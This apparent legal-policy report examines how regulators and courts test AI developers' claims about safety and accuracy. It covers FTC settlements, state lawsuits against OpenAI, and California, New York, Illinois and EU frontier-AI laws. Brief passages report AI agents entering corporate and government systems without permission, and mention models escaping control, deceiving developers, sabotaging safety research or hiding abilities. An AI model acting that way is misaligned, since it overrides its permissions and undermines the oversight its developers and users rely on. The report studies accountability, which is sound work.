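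The **benefit if the claim is true** is a reason for some leniency. A reliable refusal rate helps the chatbot company decide how much protection to add and helps governments judge whether safeguards are improving. If the regulator asks for so much evidence that developers delete the figure, both lose that information.

The **cost of obtaining proof** depends on which meaning of the claim the developer has to support. Sending a model 1,000 requests and checking the replies is cheap, so the developer has little excuse for doing it badly. Measuring how the model handles skilled people who disguise their requests and keep trying requires biologists, security specialists and much more time. Following *POM*, a court would probably tell a developer that can't afford this work to claim less. For example, the card could state who wrote the requests and that nobody tried to disguise them.

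The last factor is **what experts in the field consider reasonable**, which gives the regulator no firm answer. The developer's experts might be satisfied with 1,000 direct requests and two biologists to check the replies. If the model refused 99% of those requests, the 95% confidence interval for its refusal rate on requests of that kind would be about 98.2% to 99.5%. With 99 refusals out of only 100 requests, the interval would be about 94.6% to 99.8%. Both intervals account only for sampling error, not for the possibility that real attackers ask quite different questions.

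The regulator's experts might object that a rate per request is the wrong measure. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others. Someone who tries 100 times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The experts would want the developer to measure it by having skilled people attack the model repeatedly. The experts would also have to decide how many people should do this, for how long, and whether a vague or partial answer counts as a refusal.

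Both groups of experts could be credible. The medical researchers in *POM* could draw on long experience of randomised trials, but specialists in testing AI for dangerous capabilities have no comparable record. The result may therefore depend on whether a judge or the FTC decides the case. If a judge takes the trial judge's approach in *Lane Labs*, a developer with a respectable expert could win. If the FTC decides and prefers the stricter experts, an appeals court following *POM* would probably defer to it.

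The second route has become less certain. The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states, ruled in *Intuit v. FTC* that the FTC may not try deceptive advertising claims before its own administrative judge. The court cancelled an order over advertisements that called TurboTax, a tax preparation product, "free". If the FTC has to bring such a case in federal court, it must persuade a judge or jury that its experts are right, without the deference it received in *POM*.

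A developer that wrote "proven to refuse" would need enough evidence to satisfy the relevant scientific community. If that community accepts no test as conclusive, no developer could safely make the claim, however good its model.

### Britain, Canada and the European Union

The rules for the same claim differ elsewhere, mainly in who has to prove it, when the evidence must exist, and what happens to a company that has none.

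| | Who has to prove what | When the evidence must exist | Usual remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The FTC must show that the company lacked a reasonable basis | Before publication | An order restricting future claims, with penalties for breaking it |
| United Kingdom (advertising code) | The advertiser must show adequate evidence | Before publication | Withdrawal or correction of the advertisement, and a published ruling |
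| Canada (product performance) | The seller must prove that it had an adequate and proper test | Before publication | An order to stop, a corrective notice and a financial penalty |
| European Union | National law sets the burden, but an authority can make the trader prove accuracy | When the authority asks | Orders to stop, and fines under national law |

Rule 3.7 of the UK's main advertising code, which covers websites and other non-broadcast advertising, requires marketers to hold documentary evidence before they publish a claim that consumers are likely to regard as objective. The Advertising Standards Authority, the industry-funded body that applies the code, may treat a claim as misleading if the evidence is inadequate. It can't impose fines. It relies mainly on publicity and on publishers refusing advertisements, and it can refer persistent offenders to public authorities with legal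 powers. The rule doesn't specify what evidence would be adequate for a claim about an AI model's refusal rate, so the authority would have to decide, perhaps with an expert's help.

Canada's rule covers statements about a product's performance, efficacy or length of life, and a claimed refusal rate is very probably a statement about performance. The Competition Tribunal, a specialist court, considered what makes a test "adequate and proper" in *Imperial Brush* (2008), which concerned products meant to remove dangerous deposits from chimneys. It held that a test should reflect the risk the product is meant to prevent, control for other influences on the result, and use more than one sample where possible. The test need not establish the claim with certainty. Small companies have the same duty to test as large ones.

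A list of 1,000 direct requests might fail the first of these requirements, because a determined attacker would probably disguise the request. Still, *Imperial Brush* gives a developer criteria for designing a test, though it doesn't name a procedure. Canada took a different approach in 2024, when it required companies to use an internationally recognised methodology to support claims about the environmental benefits of their business.

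A Canadian court can fine a company up to C$10 million for its first breach of the product rule, or up to three times the benefit the company gained if that is more. The company can avoid the fine by showing that it took due care to prevent the breach.

In the United States, a first order often carries no fine. POM received only restrictions on future advertising. The maximum penalty for later breaking such an order was $53,088 per violation in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring. An order can also control what an advertisement includes. The FTC's *In the Matter of Thompson Medical Company, Inc* (1984) required the seller of Aspercreme to include an explicit disclaimer about aspirin in its television and radio advertisements.

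In the EU, Article 12 of the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) requires member states to let courts or authorities demand evidence that a trader's factual claims are accurate. If the trader provides none, or too little, the court or authority may treat the claim as inaccurate. The article doesn't require the trader to have held the evidence when it made the claim, so a developer might be able to rely on a test it ran afterwards. An authority must also consider the trader's legitimate interests before it demands evidence, and a developer could cite this to ask that its test questions be kept confidential. The directive protects only consumers, but a companion directive of 2006 provides a similar power over advertising aimed at businesses.

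None of these rules specifies how to test a refusal rate, so the burden of proof could decide a close case. Suppose a court hears both groups of experts on the 1,000 requests and finds them equally convincing. The FTC would lose in an American court because it must prove that the developer lacked a reasonable basis. The developer would lose in Canada because it must prove that its test was adequate. A developer that publishes one model card for both countries therefore has to satisfy the Canadian rule or leave the figure out.

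## Enforcement against unproven AI claims

The closest real case to the 99% refusal rate claim is the FTC's case against Workado, the seller of a detector for AI-written text. The case documents show in some detail what the agency expects from a company that makes a numerical claim about an AI system's performance.

### Workado's 98%

Workado sold its AI Content Detector mainly to marketers, students and other writers who wanted to know whether their text would look machine-written. Users pasted in text, and the tool coloured each sentence red, orange or green. For a time, unlimited use cost $49 a month. Until June 2024, Workado claimed on its website that the tool was 98% or 98.3% accurate and could recognise text from systems including ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard.

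According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado's tool used a free model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. The students trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado advertised that the tool had learned from blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the students used neither. They also used no text from chatbots other than ChatGPT.

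The students tested their model on academic text, general text and a mixture of the two, using data they had kept out of the training set, and posted the results online. Workado took its 98.3% from the results for academic text. It ran no tests of its own on the marketing copy and other plain writing that its customers submitted. On general text, the students' best accuracy figure was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of AI-written passages.

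The last figure became the best-known number in the case. The FTC's press release called 53% the tool's accuracy rate on general content, but in the complaint it is the share of AI-written text that the model caught. Accuracy also counts correct verdicts on human writing, so a detector that labelled everything "human" would catch no AI text and still be 50% accurate on an even mixture. If the 53.2% and the 74.5% came from one test with equal amounts of each kind, the model must have recognised about 96% of the human writing. A teacher using it to look for AI essays would then have missed almost half of them but rarely flagged an honest student's work. Neither the advertised 98% nor the figure in the press release separated these two kinds of error.

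The FTC alleged that the claim was "false or misleading, or was not substantiated" when Workado made it, so the agency could have won on either theory. The students' results supported both, because they showed that Workado had no proof for general text and suggested that the claim was wrong. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no judge ruled on either theory. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the FTC would treat a developer whose untested claim might well be true.

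### What the Workado order requires

The FTC's *Decision and Order* against Workado became final in August 2025 and normally lasts 20 years. It bars Workado from making claims about how well its products detect AI content unless the company holds "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Workado must have that evidence when it first makes a claim and whenever it repeats the claim. The evidence must be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness by the standards of the relevant field, and Workado must consider it alongside any reliable evidence against the claim. The repeat requirement matters for AI products because a detector that works on current chatbots may fail on later ones.

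Workado paid no money. It had to email its subscribers to explain the settlement, keep records and report to the agency.

The order doesn't specify how to test a detector. It sets no minimum accuracy, sample size or list of chatbots to include, and it doesn't require anyone outside the company to do the testing. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing. The agency agreed that independent tests can help to substantiate a claim but declined because it thought the ban on unsupported claims was enough.

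The closest thing to a test specification is the list of records that Workado must keep about any evidence it relies on. They include:

- the reasons for choosing a method and a measure of performance
- the test data, where it came from and how Workado processed it
- the steps taken to keep training data out of the test
- the reasons for thinking that the test data suits the product's expected uses
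- any statistical analysis, including tables that break down right and wrong verdicts

Workado's original claim would have failed on the fourth item, since research abstracts are a poor substitute for marketing copy. The company must also keep any tests that contradict its claims, so it can't advertise the best result and discard the rest. But the list only sets out which questions a company must answer, so a developer could document every choice behind its 1,000 requests about biological weapons and still not know whether the FTC would accept the result.

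In the email that the FTC drafted, Workado told customers that it had stopped making the 98% claim and would make no more accuracy claims unless it could prove them. The order allows Workado to commission a proper test, or perhaps to advertise the students' 74.5% figure with an explanation, but requires neither. A seller of detectors has little reason to advertise that its product is wrong about a quarter of the time.

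### Robot lawyers, face recognition and weapons scanners

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a service it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". It offered to draft legal documents and to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only an email address. The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had employed no lawyers to check the quality of its work. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. It may no longer claim that the service performs like a real lawyer without evidence. No standard test for a robot lawyer existed, but an obvious first step was to have lawyers grade its documents.

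IntelliVision's claims were easier to check. The company advertised that its facial recognition software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and no racial or gender bias. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, regularly tests facial recognition software and publishes the results. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision's algorithms were not among the top 100 in the laboratory's tests in December 2023, and that their error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. The company also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC, it used images of about 100,000 people. IntelliVision paid nothing, but the FTC's order requires it to have competent and reliable testing before it makes claims about accuracy or bias. Workado's order is looser, since it allows analyses, research and "other evidence"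 as well as tests.

Evolv, which sells security scanners to schools and stadiums, advertised that its AI could detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. The FTC alleged that one school's scanners missed a seven-inch knife, which a student then used in a stabbing in October 2022. The school made the scanners more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. Evolv settled in November 2024. It paid no penalty, but it had to let some schools cancel their contracts, and it may not make unsupported claims about detection or false alarms. Like a detection rate, a refusal rate for dangerous requests can mislead when reported alone, because a model could refuse 100% of requests about biological weapons by refusing every question about biology.

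Texas brought the case closest to hospital use of a language model. Pieces Technologies sold software that summarises patients' records, and it advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a statement the model has made up. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced that his investigation had found that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported the rate accurately.

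To be 95% confident that Pieces's true rate of severe hallucinations was below 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find none. They would also need an agreed definition of "severe". The settlement carried no fine and let Pieces choose the size of its test and its definition. If Pieces advertises such a figure, it must either disclose what the figure means and how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. The FTC later declined to impose such an outside check on Workado.

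### Why the FTC dropped its Rytr order

Rytr's AI writing tool could generate customer reviews from a few words of instruction. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the reviews contained invented details and that some subscribers had produced thousands of them. The company agreed to an order to stop offering the feature. In December 2025, after reviewing its earlier AI cases under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, the FTC set the order aside. It concluded that the complaint had not shown a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

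The FTC had objected to what Rytr's customers might do with the tool, not to Rytr's claims about it. Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, opposed the case partly for that reason when the agency brought it. Both voted for the DoNotPay settlement, announced the same day as the Rytr case, and both were on the three-member Commission that issued the final Workado order. The FTC also kept bringing cases over AI claims in 2026. The reversal in Rytr therefore suggests that the current Commission wants to see a misleading statement by the seller before it acts. It is only weak evidence that the agency has lost interest in unsupported claims.

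### The proposed policy on accuracy

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to explain how the federal ban on deception applies to AI models, and when it overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful answers. In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement on the accuracy of AI outputs. The FTC uses such statements to tell companies how it intends to apply existing law, but they don't create new offences or bind the courts.

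An inaccurate answer from a chatbot is legally deceptive only if the developer led users to expect better. TechFreedom's objection about puffery and Sayyed's call for survey evidence both concern how the FTC would prove that expectation. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories want the whole proposal withdrawn.

A substantiation duty covers the claims a developer makes about its product, so it does not apply when a chatbot merely gives the wrong name for a city's mayor. Under a policy on accuracy, the FTC would ask whether the developer had led the user to expect the right name. If the developer advertises that the model answers 95% of factual questions correctly, the substantiation duty requires a test that supports the 95%, and a single wrong answer is almost no evidence for or against that figure.

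The two also differ in how far a developer can protect itself by saying less. Deleting the 95% figure removes any need to substantiate it, but may not help under an accuracy policy if the FTC finds that the company's overall presentation of the chatbot implies a promise of accuracy. The dispute about survey evidence matters because it affects how readily the agency can find implied promises, and therefore how much protection a developer gains by removing explicit ones.

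### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The FTC issued demands of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. The agency wants marketing materials, privacy policies and documents about incidents in which the companies' AI agents entered corporate and government systems without permission. Engadget relayed a report that the FTC plans to question the companies' top executives and to send demands to other AI companies later. OpenAI said that safety was paramount and that it would cooperate, according to Under30CEO's *FTC Investigation Targets OpenAI and Anthropic*.

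By asking for marketing and incident records together, the FTC can compare what a company told the public about its safeguards with what its staff knew. Some safeguard claims are quite easy to check. If a developer had publicly said it tests its agents in isolated environments, the FTC could use the developer's own logs to check what it had done to confirm the isolation, and when. So the investigation could lead to a substantiation case against a frontier developer without anyone having to settle how to measure a model's dangerous capabilities. It could equally lead to a case about poor security, or to no case.

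### What Florida accuses OpenAI of

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, defective design and public nuisance. It blames ChatGPT for suicides, violence and addiction among teenagers, and argues that OpenAI attracted users by presenting the product as safe and reliable. Florida has yet to prove these allegations.

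The statements it quotes vary in how specific they are. OpenAI described safety as "core to our mission", which is close to puffery. Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", a comparison with human professionals much like DoNotPay's. OpenAI also claimed that its ChatGPT agent beat human performance "by a significant margin" on realistic data science tasks. This is the quoted claim most like Workado's, because a regulator could ask what test and tasks OpenAI used and which people it compared the agent with.

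Florida's case about what OpenAI said and didn't say rests on two legal theories, falsity and omission, with no separate count for lack of proof. In its count for deceptive practices, the state treats the claims about ChatGPT's abilities as false because the product often gives wrong answers.

| Allegation | Theory | What a court would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT is safe | Falsity | What users took "safe" to mean, and whether ChatGPT met that description |
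| OpenAI falsely claimed that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing | Falsity, in a claim about proof | What OpenAI told users about its testing, what testing it did, and whether that was adequate |
| OpenAI failed to warn of self-harm, addiction and other dangers | Omission | Whether the dangers were real and important to users, and whether OpenAI disclosed them |
| OpenAI lacked adequate evidence for its safety claims when it made them | Lack of proof | Florida does not plead this separately |

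Florida's allegation that Altman pushed out GPT-4o, an earlier model behind ChatGPT, without enough safety review comes closest to a substantiation case. A statement that OpenAI had tested ChatGPT adequately would be an establishment claim, and a court would have to examine OpenAI's tests and form a view of what adequate testing involves. But Florida would first have to identify a statement that conveyed this message to consumers, and a general commitment to safety might not be enough.

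Florida also alleges that OpenAI offered a dangerous product without adequate testing, and that doing so was both an unfair practice and negligent. Unlike a substantiation case, this allegation does not depend on OpenAI having said anything about safety.

Florida could have pleaded that OpenAI lacked proof for its claims. The state's consumer law requires courts to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations of the federal ban on deception, which include the requirement that companies have a reasonable basis for what they claim. Florida may have left out this argument because it believes it can show actual harm, which is far more persuasive to a jury than missing evidence. Alleging falsity also fits better with the state's request for civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, which depend on showing that OpenAI knew or should have known it was misleading people.

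The choice of legal theory affects what other developers learn from the case. A developer worried about a suit over omissions will publish more warnings. A developer worried about a suit over falsity will avoid statements that a single bad conversation could seem to disprove, even if it has tested the model thoroughly. Only the third theory gives a developer with good tests a clear advantage over one with none.

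Florida and OpenAI will probably also dispute what OpenAI's words mean. One of its advertisements stated that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Read narrowly, this means that the default settings for teenagers reduce harmful answers, which OpenAI could test by comparing accounts with and without those settings. Florida reads it as a promise that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, which no comparison of settings could establish.

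### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026, the day the FTC sent its demands, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, feeds delusions and encourages suicide and violence. According to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*, which drew on Associated Press reporting, they also accuse OpenAI of misleading users into believing it had tested ChatGPT adequately. One complaint calls the company's models "cyberhacking agents", a reference to the recent break-ins.

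The states seem to be combining allegations of false statements and omissions, much as Florida did. According to Opsahl (2026), *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, Iowa's case is mainly about missing warnings and restrictions, while Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana alleged misleading statements about safety. News reports of the suits do not mention a separate claim that OpenAI lacked evidence for its statements.

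The remedies sought vary by state. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* lists financial penalties, clear disclosure of risks and an end to practices the states consider deceptive. Arkansas also wants the court to halt testing of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports a demand to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values. Like a reverse onus, this would put the burden of proof on the developer, but it would apply to building a model instead of describing one. To comply, OpenAI would need a test of alignment that a court accepts, which does not exist, and it could not avoid the requirement by making no claims about its models.

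OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It conceded that no system is perfect, pointed to its parental controls and break reminders, and called for industry-wide policies. In August it had launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states argue that these additions don't show the product is now safe enough. Under a substantiation duty, OpenAI also wouldn't be able to use a safeguard introduced in August to support a claim published in the spring.

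The reply makes the factual claim that many competitors lack such protections. A company defending itself in the press is in much the same position as Nike was, and a court applying California's test might treat the statement as commercial speech. The claim is at least easy to verify, since anyone can check which chatbots have parental controls.

### Precise claims and vague ones

The settlements with Workado, IntelliVision, Evolv and Pieces all involved claims about a product's accuracy. DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" claim was vaguer, but it still implied a comparison with human lawyers. All five companies are far smaller than OpenAI, and all five settled. A settlement binds only the company that signs it and sets no precedent, so none of these cases establishes how much evidence an AI claim needs.

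No court appears to have ruled on a broad claim that a frontier model is safe. The nine state suits may not produce such a ruling, because OpenAI could settle or a court could decide the cases on product design or missing warnings without ruling on the advertising. The suits also focus on harm to ordinary users, so even a clear ruling on whether ChatGPT is safe for teenagers would not settle what evidence is needed to support a claim about biological weapons in a model card.

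Regulators have understandably started with cases they can prove. They can compare a percentage with test data, and a small company is less likely to fight. But a developer's lawyer who studied only the settlements could conclude that numbers are the risky part of a launch post. Workado is under a 20-year order for claiming "98% accurate", while no company has so far been penalized for saying "safety is core to our mission". If the states win on OpenAI's general assurances, vague wording will no longer look safer.

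## Frontier AI laws that require publication and forbid misleading statements

A developer that fears a lawsuit over a precise claim can usually delete the claim. California's SB 53 makes this less useful by requiring the largest of the companies that train the most capable models to publish something about catastrophic risk with every new model. The law also bans false or misleading statements about that risk. New York and Illinois have passed laws with much the same wording. In the European Union, most of the information goes to a regulator instead of the public.

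### What SB 53 makes developers publish

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, and the law took effect in January 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" and has heavier duties if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

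Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new or substantially modified model available to others. Most of the required contents are administrative, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its safety framework. It can put all of this in the model card.

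A large developer must also publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe how the company decides which capabilities are dangerous, how it checks whether a model has them, what safeguards it then applies and how it uses outside assessors. The company can change the framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

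The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The claim that a model gives "no meaningful help with biological weapons" is clearly about this kind of risk. Advertising law remains the main check on claims outside the definition, such as a coding score of 80% or a promise that a chatbot is safe for teenagers.

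SB 53 doesn't tell developers how to test for any of these dangers. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, explained that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they handle catastrophic risks. A developer must run any test it promises in its framework, but if it promises only that staff will consider the available evidence about biology, it has committed to very little.

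### An exception that rewards evidence

SB 53 bans two kinds of misleading statements. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks.

Neither ban mentions advertising or sales. A developer could break the law with a misleading statement in an interview, blog post or research paper, as well as in a launch post. The state's Attorney General therefore wouldn't need to show that a model card promotes a product. The developer could still raise a First Amendment defence.

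Both bans exempt a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", and a developer must meet both conditions. Suppose two developers publish the sentence about biological weapons, and it proves false of both their models. The first had run a trial with volunteers and asked outside biologists to review the results, so it has a good chance of showing that its mistake was reasonable. The second had run no tests. Its executives may have sincerely believed the sentence, which would show good faith, but they would struggle to explain why it was reasonable to reassure the public without testing.

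This is a weak form of substantiation. Evidence protects a developer whose claim turns out to be wrong, so a developer that is unsure has a reason to test first. The word "was" also suggests that a court should look at what the developer knew when it made the statement, in which case a test run afterwards would not help.

However, the exception falls short of a substantiation duty because it matters only if the statement was false or misleading. A developer that publishes an untested claim that turns out to be true doesn't need the exception, unless a court accepts the FTC's theory that such a claim is misleading because it implies the developer has evidence.

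It is also unclear how much evidence makes a statement reasonable. A short in-house quiz might be enough if rival developers rely on similar ones and experts have not agreed on anything better. The FTC did not count competitors' advertisements in Pfizer's favour, but "reasonable under the circumstances" seems to allow a defence based on common practice.

It is also unclear from the text who must prove reasonableness. Courts often expect a party that relies on an exception to prove that the exception applies. Under that approach, once the Attorney General showed that a statement was false, the developer would have to produce its evidence, much as a seller does in Canada. But the committee's analysis describes the exception as part of the meaning of "materially false or misleading statement". If that is right, the state would have to prove that the developer was unreasonable.

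A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. One maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that could face it, although the law doesn't explain how to count violations when a company repeats a statement. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty section doesn't mention them, so the law sets no fine if they break it.

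According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators responded to the bill's opponents by adding the good-faith exception, dropping a requirement for independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million.

A developer's employees often know whether it has evidence for a claim, while the Attorney General can't easily find out. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General. If a biologist on such a team reported that the company never ran the tests that supposedly support a reassuring claim, the company could not lawfully fire them for it. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, so outsiders hired to do the testing may not be covered.

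### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 within weeks of the law taking effect. The accusation concerned the release of a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk "high", the first time it had given a model that rating. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards for models with that rating, to prevent them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

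OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. It added that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in proxy tests, which measure related abilities, and that its internal experts had confirmed this. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

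The Midas Project was not persuaded. It pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could not prove that the new one was unable to do so. The group also argued that even if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

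The complaint raises two possible breaches. The first is failing to follow a published framework. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so it doesn't apply to this breach. If a court read the framework as the Midas Project does, OpenAI's honest belief in another reading would not excuse the missing safeguards, though it might reduce the penalty. The second possible breach is misleading the public about compliance, where OpenAI's honest belief would help it if the belief was also reasonable.

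OpenAI's claim about autonomy also shows why the burden of proof matters. Under SB 53, the Attorney General would have to show that the claim was materially false or misleading. That would be difficult because OpenAI claimed only that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability and disclosed that it had relied on proxy tests. If California had instead required OpenAI to show that its tests were adequate, the lack of a definitive measure would be a serious problem for the company and also a problem for every other developer, however careful.

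Developers may respond to the case by writing looser frameworks. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the requirements of SB 53 a low floor because they let a company pick its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it describes the plan honestly. Critics have much less to check when a company promises "appropriate safeguards" than when it promises particular safeguards at a particular risk level. Having to publish reasons for a change makes it awkward to weaken a framework, but no regulator has to approve the new version.

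### New York adds a rule-maker

New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final deal replaced much of the original text with wording like California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same size thresholds, reports, bans on misleading statements and exception as California's law.

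It requires a large developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, while California's law requires only a description of how the company approaches it. The penalties also differ from California's, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The higher maximum for later violations gives a developer more reason to correct its practices after losing a case.

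The larger difference is that New York created an office inside its financial regulator to oversee the law and write rules for it. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that California did not give its oversight agency such broad power. New York's office could specify what a summary of a risk assessment must include. It might even specify what evidence makes a statement about biological weapons reasonable, which would give developers the guidance that SB 53 lacks. A developer could object that the office may only implement the Act, which doesn't mention evidence standards.

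The office may never get that far, because the Trump administration has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome. DWT warns that the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois was the first state to require an outsider to check what frontier developers do. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and makes frameworks and annual audits compulsory a year later. Its penalties match New York's. Large developers must also provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, a requirement the law describes as a way to help people verify claims about models.

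Auditors must have experience with the safety of frontier models, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it can't make the payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

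Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. How far the law verifies claims depends on what the auditor must examine, and lawyers describe this differently. Morrison Foerster describes an audit of compliance with the law's framework requirements, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes an audit of model risks and mitigations.

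If the auditor only checks whether the developer followed its framework, the auditor would confirm that the company ran the biological tests it had promised, but would not need to decide whether those tests support the earlier claim of "no meaningful help" with biological weapons. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed suggests a wider task, because it requires the auditor to report on compliance with the whole section, including the ban on misleading statements. An auditor who took this seriously would have to compare the developer's claims with its evidence. But the report need only describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", so an auditor could also report only in general terms.

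Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but nobody has an equivalent for judging whether a model could help build a weapon. In 2025, when California's bill still required audits, it postponed them until 2030, two years more than Illinois has allowed. In an earlier analysis also titled *SB 53*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the delay would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

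Two other California bills addressed the shortage of trusted checkers. Early versions of SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and offered developers of certified models some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill was aimed at what developers publish, but a certificate under SB 813 could have served as evidence for a safety claim, and the legal protection would have given developers a reason to pay for the testing behind it.

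### A report to the regulator in Europe

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking their safeguards. The evaluations must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the Act doesn't name any. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, sets out one way to comply. A developer that signs it agrees to send a model report to the European Commission's AI Office, normally before releasing the model in the EU. The report must explain why the developer considers the model's risks acceptable and describe the evaluations behind that judgement.

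The public may see much less, because the code requires the developer to publish a summary of its report only where that is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and the summary can leave out sensitive details. The AI Act allows fines for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. A misleading sentence in a launch post falls mainly under each member state's consumer protection rules.

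This arrangement lets a developer show the AI Office evidence that is too dangerous to publish, such as which biological questions it asked a model and how the model answered. But a hospital or software company choosing between models can't read the report, so it still has to rely on the developer's public claims and hope that the regulator would object to a bad one.

| | Must publish | Must not mislead | Must hold evidence | Must be audited | Names a test method |
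|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework, and risk summaries with each model | Yes, unless the statement was in good faith and reasonable | Only indirectly, through the exception and the developer's own framework | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, with a detailed framework | As in California | As in California | No | No, but a regulator can make rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, with machine-readable summaries | As in California | As in California | Yes, every year from 2028 | No |
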